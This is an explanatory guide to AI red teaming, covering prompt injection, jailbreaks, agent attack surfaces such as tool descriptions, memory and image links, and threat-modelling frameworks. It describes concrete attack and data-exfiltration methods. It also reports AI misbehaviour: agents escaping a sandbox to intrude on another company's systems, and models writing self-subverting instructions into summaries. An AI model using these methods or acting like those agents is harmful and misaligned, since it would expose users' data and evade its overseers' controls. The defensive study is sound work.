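# The skills and tools of an AI red team: threat modelling, prompt engineering and machine-learning security

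## What an AI red team does and what it tests

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI system with its owner's permission, to find its failures and report them before somebody else exploits them. The system may be a bare language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues), a chatbot built on such a model, or an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, call tools such as email or a database, and act on the results. The team reports what it tried, what worked, how often, and what harm could follow. Other people often make the repairs. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams work out what to do about them.

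Official definitions of a red team predate AI red teaming. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) also treats imitating an adversary as the defining feature. AI red teams have broadened this definition. Bullwinkel's team also plays ordinary users with no ill intent, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot, because a model can do harm when nobody is attacking it. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) describes how Air Canada ended up in court after a customer relied on a refund policy for bereaved travellers that its chatbot had invented. A definition that requires an adversary excludes such failures. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity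 agency CISA, instead defines the practice as a third-party evaluation and a branch of software testing, which, read strictly, would exclude in-house teams like Microsoft's.

In the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, red was the enemy's colour, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency put red teams to work on classified computer systems. Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, or in 2019, according to CSO Online, which interviewed Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who launched the team. The team first attacked older kinds of machine-learning model, typically by altering an input slightly so that the model mislabelled it. Siva Kumar says that when the language model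 GPT-4 arrived, those attacks no longer worked and the team had to rebuild its tools. Agents came later, and in April 2025 Microsoft published a list of the ways they fail, based largely on interviews and foresight. The revised version, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure.

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming has lost part of its original purpose. It began as a way to question a plan before anyone acted on it, but AI companies mostly use it to test systems they have already built. That is a fair description of current practice, and the narrower sense of the term is now the usual one.

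### Penetration tests, benchmarks and bug bounties

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches the company's files and sends replies. Because of a fault in the assistant, a stranger can send an email with hidden text that causes it to forward a confidential price list.

In a penetration test, authorised testers imitate real attacks to get round the security features of an application or a network. They would try the login page, the mail server and the connection to the file store, and might well find an outdated library. They could still miss the assistant's fault, because it had permission to read the price list and to send mail, so it could email the list outside the company without any security feature failing.

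A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so it can compare models on the same test. StrongREJECT, for example, consists of 313 harmful requests. But it does not include a mailbox or a price list, and it does not cover requests like "forward this file", which look harmless but can cause harm in some settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined, while red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms or harms specific to the setting. These can later be added to a benchmark.

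A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Somebody may well send in the price list with a demonstration. The company then knows about one route, but not what the finder tried without success or whether anyone checked the other routes, because bounty hunters pick their own targets. If the bounty's rules were written for ordinary software, the company may even reject the report because there is no faulty line of code to point to. Some people therefore want separate bounty programmes for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues oppose the split, arguing that attackers take the weakest path, whether it runs through the AI or the software.

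The red team would start from the harm, a confidential file in a stranger's hands, and work backwards, as Bullwinkel's team recommends. It would try hidden text in emails, attachments and shared documents, use the outdated library too if that helped, and record how often each route worked. In practice, AI red teaming ranges from something close to a penetration test at some organisations to tests of only the generative features at others. A buyer can learn rather little from the label alone, so it is worth asking which parts of the system the team was allowed to test.

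### One request, followed through an agent

An employee asks the same assistant to find out when a supplier will deliver and add the date to the calendar. The software around the model, called the agent scaffold, carries out most of what the employee would credit to "the AI".

1. **System prompt.** The scaffold starts a text with the developer's standing instructions: what the assistant is for, what it must not do, which tools it has.
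2. **User message.** The scaffold adds the employee's request.
3. **Retrieved document.** It searches the company's files and pastes in a page about deliveries that a colleague wrote.
4. **Tool call.** The model processes the whole text and produces a structured request to fetch the supplier's latest email. The model cannot open a mailbox; the scaffold carries out the request.
5. **Tool result.** The scaffold appends the email to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The model now produces another tool call, for the calendar entry, and the scaffold appends that result as well.
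6. **Memory.** The scaffold stores a note, say that this supplier delivers on Thursdays, and will paste it into later sessions.
7. **Reply.** The model produces an answer and the scaffold shows it to the employee.

By the end, the text contains words from the developer, the employee, a colleague, an outside supplier and the model itself. A red team has reason to test the whole path, because a fault at one step often causes harm at another. Microsoft's red team found that outside content was the most reliable way in, and that one successful injection into an agent's memory was enough to affect later sessions. Many agents also pause for a person's approval before a risky action, but the team defeated this safeguard more consistently than any other. It sometimes wore the approver out with requests, or split an action into steps that didn't seem to need checking individually.

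### Why instructions and data mix

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this sequence combines system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers mark the parts with role tags, such as "system", "user" or "tool", and train the model to give system text more authority than user text and to treat tool output as information only. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence. The model learns in training to give them weight, and nothing outside the model enforces these distinctions.

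Engineers have fixed this flaw in other systems by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone lines once carried voices and control signals together, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Phone companies fixed this by sending the control signals through a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command and pass the user's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is possible for language models, because they only predict the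 next token and have no internal separation between instructions and data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that holds more authority than the people who can steer it, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

His statement that models draw no distinction between instructions and data is a little too strong, because models do learn one, though it is unreliable. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models to identify which role a model assigned to each passage. The models did represent roles, but they assigned them largely by how a passage sounded, often despite its role tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. In another experiment,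 ordinary injections in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, against which they succeeded in 26% of trials. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of the resistance comes from familiarity with known attacks. If they are right, a model's resistance to those attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones. For practical work, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend the cautious assumption that a model which receives untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its input.

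### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model break its own rules, for example by explaining something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should follow. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker hides it in content the model will read. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV that orders a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the model treats that line as a command. The candidate never has access to the system, and the victim is the recruiter who legitimately uses it.

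People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that many people use the term to mean jailbreaking. His test, which Maxime reproduces in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. If it has not, there is no prompt injection. If a shop's chatbot is instructed never to offer a discount, and a customer gets one by typing something that overrides that instruction, the customer has carried out a direct injection. This is hardly a jailbreak, because the model's own safety rules don't forbid discounts. A user who persuades a model with no developer instructions to give an answer its safety rules forbid has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection. A customer who overrides the shop's instructions to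 get such an answer has done both. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as an injection whenever it works by imitating a more trusted role, so two teams can classify the same attack differently.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaks but does little to protect the price list, because forwarding a file is a harmless task that the assistant performs every day. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a community project on software security.

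Neither kind of attack works every time. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack might succeed once in a hundred tries, or ten times, or ninety. Red teams therefore report an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful tries divided by the total number of tries. The rate is meaningful only if the team defines what counts as one try.

### Three bodies of skill

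AI red teaming draws on threat modelling, prompt engineering, and software and machine-learning security. Threat modelling means stating who may attack, what they know and control, what they want and what would count as harm. Prompt engineering means writing input that steers a model. Software and machine-learning security deals with flaws in the code, permissions and data around a model and in the way models learn. For example, a payments department whose assistant summarises incoming email and answers questions about old correspondence could bring in one specialist from each field.

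The threat modeller asks who would profit, and thinks of a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox and writes that the supplier's bank details have changed. The assistant summarises the email accurately but leaves out the mail program's warning about an unusual sender, and a clerk pays the wrong account. The email contained no hidden command and the software worked as designed, so neither the prompt engineer nor the security engineer would find a fault.

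The prompt engineer sends an email containing a blunt order for the assistant to forward the latest invoice. The assistant doesn't forward it, and either colleague would probably mark the item as done. But she knows how much depends on wording, so she rewrites the order to read like a routine part of handling an invoice, and the assistant forwards the invoice in three out of twenty trials.

Meanwhile the security engineer finds that the search index holds everyone's mail, with no check on who is asking, so a clerk with an innocent question can receive a passage from the director's correspondence. The threat modeller missed this because the design document shows one mailbox per user, and the prompt engineer missed it because the answer was fluent and correct, with no sign of where it came from. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a real case in which the flaw was also outside the model. A video-processing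 application built on generative AI used an outdated media library, and an attacker could have exploited it with a crafted video file to reach internal resources.

Published work suggests that red teams seldom combine AI skills with conventional security skills. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. Papers don't fully reflect what teams do in practice, though, and some companies deliberately combine the skills. NVIDIA puts security testers and data scientists on the same team or on adjacent ones. One of its examples is an application that passes a model's output to a function that runs it as code. A prompt engineer who tested only the model would record some odd output, and a security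 engineer who didn't consider the model a source of hostile input might ignore the function. Together, the two weaknesses let an outsider run code on the company's machine.

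## Where an attacker can reach a model, an agent and its tools

An AI system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. An entry point is any place where someone the owner doesn't fully trust can add text, an image or a file that the model will process. An outbound channel is any route by which information leaves the system or an action takes effect outside it. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that the owner trusts to different degrees.

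The office assistant's mailbox is an entry point because any stranger can write to it. A trust boundary lies between the mailbox and the text that the scaffold builds for the model. The reply function is an outbound channel, and a shared folder is both an entry point and an outbound channel if the assistant reads and saves files there. The calendar can also be an outbound channel. If the assistant adds a delivery date and lists the supplier as a guest, the calendar program emails the entry's title and description to the supplier. A team that lists only the tools with "send" in their names will miss that channel.

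### Chat boxes, system prompts and documents

The model interface is a chat box or a programming interface. Anyone with an account can write to it, or anyone at all if it is on a public website. People try jailbreaks and direct injection here because the model treats the input as the user's request. Blockchain News reports that in July 2025 researchers got ChatGPT to disclose Windows product keys by presenting the request as a puzzle game. An attacker's gain depends on whose authority the agent uses. Most of the harm is limited to the attacker's own account if the agent can reach only that account, but if the agent runs a shop for all customers, one customer's message can affect the others.

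Only the developer is supposed to write the system prompt, but an attacker who gets access to the file that holds it can change it. Many scaffolds also fill gaps in the system prompt with data from elsewhere, such as the user's display name, so a stranger can choose an instruction as a display name and have it reach the model with the developer's authority. The best-known case of 2025 came from inside xAI. In May, its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that somebody had changed its system prompt without authorisation. Red teams also like to report that they got a model to reveal its system prompt. This is a serious finding if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise a minor one that mainly helps with writing later attacks.

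Retrieved documents have many more possible authors, because anyone who can put a file where the scaffold's search will find it can supply one. Hidden instructions in such a file reach the model along with the rest of the text. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The attacker writes instructions in tiny white letters on a white page. A reader can't see them, but Copilot removes colour and font size before the model processes the text, so the model receives them as ordinary text. When somebody uses the document as a source, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then affect the next one. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026 and tried twice to fix it. Måløy published after 144 days, when there was still no fix, but withheld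 the text of the attack.

The person who wrote a retrieved passage may be several systems away from the agent. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes the SalesBleed case, which Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026. A poisoned enquiry submitted through a sales form could take over agents in Salesforce's Agentforce and steal customer data without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed the three flaws involved by 19 August. Coding agents have the same problem with a software project's files. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, mentions a test of whether instructions in a README or a similar file could push eleven popular coding agents towards running a dangerous command. Ten were vulnerable to at least some of the scenarios.

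### Tools and the servers that supply them

A tool description is a short text in which the tool's maker explains to the model what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The scaffold usually loads the descriptions of all connected tools at the start of a session, so a poisoned description can steer the model even if the model never calls that tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also instructed the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents as an extra argument. In another demonstration, one server's description changed how the model used a legitimate email tool from a different server, so that messages went to the attacker. A maker can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. The red team should therefore save the description and check later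 whether it has changed, using the full text that the model receives because many programs show the user only a shortened version.

Tool results are whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a support ticket or an error message. Even a tool that works correctly will deliver an attacker's text if the attacker controls the source. OpenAI's description of GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, lists a tool's output among the things an attacker may control, along with part of a file, a banner on a web page and the body of an email. Willison reports a case that the security company PromptArmor found in Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page with advice on integrating some software contained instructions in letters one pixel high. The instructions led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and then have a subagent, a second agent to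 which it could hand part of the work, send them out by visiting a malicious site.

Many tools now reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, either on the user's machine or on someone else's. Whoever writes or hosts the server controls the tool descriptions, the results and the code that runs between them. Mistakes in that code matter as much as malice. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server was supposed to confine an agent to certain folders. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* summarises an August 2025 finding that the server only checked whether a requested path started with the name of a permitted folder. With such a check, permission for a folder called "sales" also opens a neighbouring one called "sales-private", so an injection can reach a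 folder the owner meant to exclude. Blockchain News also mentions three flaws from January 2026 in Anthropic's Git MCP server. Anthropic created the protocol, so these flaws show that servers from reputable authors need testing too.

### Memory, and text that passes between agents

The model usually writes to an agent's long-term memory through a tool call, so anyone whose text can steer the model can also write to that memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT in which injected text modified the memory and so continued to influence later conversations. The text could arrive by email or through any other service the user had connected, such as Google Drive, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. A red team has to test memory over at least two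 sessions, one to plant the note and a fresh one to look for its effect. It must also clear the memory between trials, because a note left from one trial can make the next one succeed.

Scaffolds also keep a shorter-lived store. When a session grows too long for the model's input, many scaffolds have the model summarise what has happened and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Willison reports that in 2026 OpenAI found some of its models, while still in training, writing instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later work, with no attacker involved. A team that considers only which outsiders can write to a store would miss the model itself.

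In a system of several agents, one agent's output is another agent's input. The receiving agent may trust a message from a fellow agent more than a stranger's email, even though the message may contain the stranger's words. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had found injections that were also meant to make the agent copy them into its own output, where another agent might read them. In one example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the email contained a hidden request, with a plausible technical reason, to quote the whole message in the reply, and the assistant did so. In another, a dataset for a spreadsheet contained a fake system warning, and the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. A third injection imitated a compaction note and led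 the agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is assembled.

In the email and file examples, the attacker and the target were both research models based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI also got a longer attack to work against GPT-5.5, using a chain of Slack messages that drew the agent away from its task step by step. All these attacks were simulated, and Cross points out that the published examples show only a single agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. The principle is also older than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, a worm with a self-copying prompt that researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built in 2024 and tried on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA.

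Such an attack keeps spreading only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. As an invented example, suppose an agent's message goes to 50 people, 40% of them have an agent that reads it, and the injection works in 3% of those cases. The average is 50 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.6, so the attack dies out. If the agent can write to a mailing list of 200 people, the average is 2.4 and the attack grows. A success rate that seems low enough in a test of one agent may therefore be too high for an agent that can email many people, and a cap on recipients helps even if the model gets no better at resisting injections. In Radware's attack, by contrast, the agent only collected addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the next emails itself, so a filter that stops agents from copying instructions would not have stopped it.

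### Links, images and the person who approves

Chat programs format a model's plain text, adding clickable links and images. To show an image, the program fetches it from the address the model wrote, and that address can contain stolen data. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the model doesn't need an email tool. ChatGPT guarded against this by loading images only from approved domains, but in August 2025 Willison summarised a report that the list covered part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, also relied on an image. An attacker sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot later retrieved it while answering an ordinary question, and the answer contained an image address with company data in it.

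Links that the agent itself opens work in a similar way. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* describes the ShadowLeak attack, in which an injection made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent add an employee's name and address to a link and open it, which left both in the log of a server that Radware controlled. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them, but an agent can still leak data through its choice of links. If an attacker supplies ten fixed links, one for each digit, the agent can reveal a sixteen-digit card number by opening the matching link for each digit in order. ZombieAgent used this principle to get round the restriction. Any choice that an outsider can observe therefore counts as an outbound channel in the inventory.

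The person who approves an agent's actions is also part of the attack surface. The scaffold shows them a request, often worded by the model under the influence of an attacker's text, and treats their answer as permission to act. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists confirmation before sensitive steps among the company's safeguards, along with a Watch Mode that requires the user to follow what the agent does. These safeguards need an attentive person, and even an attentive person depends on what the screen shows. A tester should compare the approval screen with the tool call behind it. If the screen reads "send the requested document to the supplier" and omits the recipient's address and the file name, a careful employee has no way to notice the theft. Some products now request approval less often. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several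 paid plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the agent doesn't stop for the user's approval at every step.

### Packages and models from elsewhere

Unlike the other parts, software packages and downloaded models never reach the model as text. A package runs underneath the agent with whatever rights the scaffold has. A downloaded model may have learned, from training data that somebody tampered with, to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Maintainers can change packages and models, and so can anyone who takes over a maintainer's account. Agents can also exploit flaws in this software from inside their environment. Cross recounts that in July 2026 agents in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog Artifactory, a product for storing and distributing packages, and intruded into the systems of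 the AI company Hugging Face over about four and a half days. No outsider had planted anything, but Artifactory was part of the attack surface because the agents' isolation depended on it.

### Why harmless parts become dangerous together

Reading mail, searching files and sending replies each do little harm alone, but an attacker can steal data from an agent that does all three. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes this risk to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. If any of the three is really missing, this kind of theft fails, however readily the model follows injected instructions. Users often create the combination themselves. Someone who connects a mail tool from one maker and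 a file tool from another can end up with all three, though neither maker built an unsafe product.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. As long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because "change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or placing an order, where no data leaves the system.

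Meta gives the example of an email agent that a spam message could manipulate into stealing data. The developer can let the agent process mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox (for instance, in a test environment), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option has drawbacks. An assistant that ignores strangers is of little use to a sales department, and restricting it to trusted senders also fails when a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox. The agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the web pages the agent has read are still in its input.

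Meta treats a session as new if it starts with a fresh context window, meaning an empty model input. This works only if the input really is empty. Suppose an agent reads the open web on Monday and stores a note, and on Tuesday it works on internal systems and can send email. It has two properties on each day. But if the scaffold pastes Monday's note into Tuesday's input, Tuesday's session also contains a stranger's text. It then has all three properties, and the agent breaks the rule without appearing to. A team that checks an agent against the rule should therefore first check what its memory carries from one session to the next.

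### Two agents that pass and still do damage

An agent can satisfy Meta's rule and still be unsafe, although a diagram that accompanied the rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled the overlap of any two properties "Safe". For example, an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project might read reports from anyone and be able to label, merge and close them. It sees no private data, since everything in the tracker is public, so it satisfies both Willison's test and Meta's. But an attacker could submit a report with an injection that makes the agent close all reports about one security flaw as duplicates. The developers would then miss the flaw, and people would go on using vulnerable software.

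The bug tracker could fairly be counted as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But then a team can apply the rule correctly only if it has already worked out what an attacker could do with each tool. Untrusted input and a tool that acts were also enough in two published attacks, neither of which had to steal anything. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a test in which GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an Andon Labs agent and got the agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. CyberScoop describes a demonstration in which a planted email made OpenAI's browser agent Atlas send a resignation letter.

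An agent can do damage without acting. The payments assistant whose summary led a clerk to pay a fraudster satisfies both rules if it can't send or change anything. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer and classes this as a lower-consequence outcome, though in a payments department it could well be the most expensive one. Meta also says the rule doesn't address the dangers of excessive privileges or mistakes by the agent, and presents it as a supplement to older principles such as giving each program only the rights it needs.

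Both rules are good for finding routes for data theft, and a red team can use them to decide where to look first, but they don't limit the damage an attack can do. OpenAI suggests thinking of a customer-service agent as a human employee who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive. The employer expects some of them to succeed, so it limits how much the employee can give away. If software outside the model caps each refund at £50 and allows 200 refunds a day, a completely successful attack costs at most £10,000 a day. The owner can decide whether that loss is bearable without knowing how often injections work.

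### Making the inventory

The team begins by searching the configuration and code for each place where the scaffold adds something to the model's input, including templates with gaps to fill, lists of MCP servers, memory and compaction. Evoke Security (2025) recommends treating all data sources, agents, models, knowledge bases and tools as nodes, mapping how data and actions flow between them, and classifying the risk of each node. For every entry point, the team records who can currently write to it. For a shared folder, "staff" is often the wrong answer because suppliers can also upload files to it.

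The red team next lists the tools and the permissions they actually have. A tool called "read calendar" may use an access key that can also write to the calendar, so an attacker who gets the key could change entries as well as read them. The list should state whose account each tool uses, what it can change, where its results go, and which limits the software enforces regardless of what the model does.

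The team then traces each untrusted input to each outbound channel. Teams often draw this as a data-flow diagram, but a table will do for a small system. For the office assistant it might begin like this:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Outbound channel to test first | What would close the route outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone with the address | Reply to the sender | The scaffold blocks company files in replies to outsiders |
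| Shared files | Staff, and suppliers with upload rights | Image address in the answer on screen | The program loads no images from outside |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address | Description in a new calendar entry | The scaffold fills in the description from a fixed template |
| Description of an added tool | The tool's maker | Arguments that go to the maker's server | The owner reviews every change before the scaffold loads it |
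| Memory note | The model, under the influence of any of these texts | Reply in a later session | The employee confirms each note before the scaffold stores it |

Five entry points and four kinds of channel (replies, image addresses, calendar descriptions and tool arguments) already make twenty routes, and the table gives one example for each entry point. The team should mark a route as closed only if something other than the model blocks it. A system prompt instruction not to send files to strangers makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the route stays open.

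Finally, the team checks the inventory against the running system, because documents go out of date and code does things that its developers have forgotten. The team can place a different harmless nonsense word at each entry point, use the assistant normally, and search for these words in the model's complete input and in all outgoing network traffic. If the word from a supplier's file turns up in another employee's session, the team has found a trust boundary that the design document omitted. If a word doesn't turn up, the assistant may not have retrieved that file for those questions, so the team should ask about the file's subject before crossing the entry point off. The test shows only that text gets through, and the team has to try an actual attack to find out whether the model would follow an instruction placed there. The team should review the inventory whenever somebody connects a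 new service, since one added tool can open a route from every entry point already on the list.

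## Threat models: deciding who attacks, what they control and what to test first

An inventory of entry points can list twenty routes through one office assistant, more than most teams have time to test well. To choose among them, the team writes a threat model that names the attacker, the attacker's knowledge and access, the goal and the harm. One for the office assistant might read: "A rival firm knows the assistant's email address and can send it messages and attachments. The firm can't read the system prompt or put files in the shared folder. It wants the confidential price list, and the harm occurs when the list reaches anyone outside the company."

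Each sentence of the threat model affects the tests. A tester playing this rival has to work through email. She shouldn't read the system prompt first, because a successful attack that depended on it would be poor evidence of what the rival could do. If the assistant promises to send the list and then doesn't, she has found odd behaviour but not the harm the threat model describes.

People also use "threat model" to mean two other things. One is a catalogue of threats, a general list of attack methods or weaknesses collected from many systems. It can remind a team of something it forgot, but its entry for "indirect prompt injection" is the same whether the system belongs to a hospital or a bakery. The other is a risk score, a number or label for ranking dangers. It should be worked out last, from the threat model. A team that receives only the score can't tell which attack to try or which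 repair would lower the score.

### Microsoft's five components

Bullwinkel and colleagues break each of their red team's findings into five parts. The *system* is the model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the team imitates. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe the attack. A tactic is a stage such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the list of steps someone else would need to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

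In their example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer, the actor, sends a message with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's poor separation of instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, since a click might install malware or give away data. Two findings with the same technique and weakness can therefore differ greatly in severity.

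The actor can also be an ordinary user, so the scheme covers failures without an attacker. But it has no separate entry for what the actor knows or controls, so a team that uses the scheme for planning should add one. Without it, a scammer who needs only an email address could have the same five entries as one who needs a stolen copy of the system prompt, although far more people could carry out the first attack.

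The five parts work well for describing an attack that has already succeeded. To choose what to attack, the team works backwards from the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest asking what the system can do and where people use it. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records, and the second use is much more dangerous. The model's limits can also rule out some tests. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, won't follow instructions written in it, so testing such attacks would probably waste the team's time.

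### What the catalogues and methods supply

STRIDE is the oldest method still in wide use. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a comparison by the security consultancy Bishop Fox. The name stands for six classes of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reviewer draws a diagram of the system and asks whether any of the six could happen in each part. STRIDE is quick to learn and covers ordinary software well, but it doesn't include any attack methods, so a reviewer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection won't learn about it from STRIDE.

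In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) uses MAESTRO to divide an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. He lists typical threats for each layer and also asks teams to look for threats that cross layers. For example, an attacker might break into the container that runs an agent, plant false data in the agent's data store, and so corrupt the next version of the model. The layers help a team notice parts it would otherwise forget, such as monitoring logs that contain customers' data. The threat lists are general, though, so a team has to delete many entries. Fake reviews in a marketplace for agents, for instance, don't matter to a company that runs one assistant.

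Huang's original version had six steps, none devoted to the attacker. The later *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases, including one for attackers, one for trust boundaries and one in which reviewers check the source code to see whether the planned protections exist. It counts a compromised agent as an attacker in its own right. Its formula for priorities multiplies a threat's severity by its likelihood and by how much of the protection is missing, then divides by the cost of the repair. The resulting order is for repairs and would be a poor guide for red-team testing, because a dangerous attack route would rank lower if it were expensive to close.

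MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics and includes case studies and countermeasures. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A team should therefore record which release it used.

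Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity level. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the higher levels, "demonstrated" and "realized", require evidence closer to real use. A new filter lets users sort techniques by level. The levels help in deciding what to read first, but they describe the evidence across all systems. A particular assistant may be safe from a technique that criminals use every week, because it lacks the tool the technique needs, yet be vulnerable to one that has worked only in a laboratory. ATLAS doesn't cover how much a particular owner would lose, and it includes little on accidents because it is about adversaries.

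OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first in the 2026 list for language-model applications, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Fourth to sixth are risks from the supply chain, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption, which is the use of computing resources without a limit. Misinformation is seventh, ahead of the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Excessive agency means that an application can do more than its task requires. OWASP (2026) checked the ranking against thousands of real incidents, and one contributor calls this the first edition to do so. That makes it better evidence of what goes wrong across the industry, but the order may not fit a given product. For example,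 improper output handling comes last, but it may be the worst flaw in an application that runs a model's output as code.

The entries are also of different kinds. Prompt injection is a technique, information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a weakness. If a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the price list, all three apply to that incident. A team that works through the list one risk at a time may test the same route three times and leave another untested.

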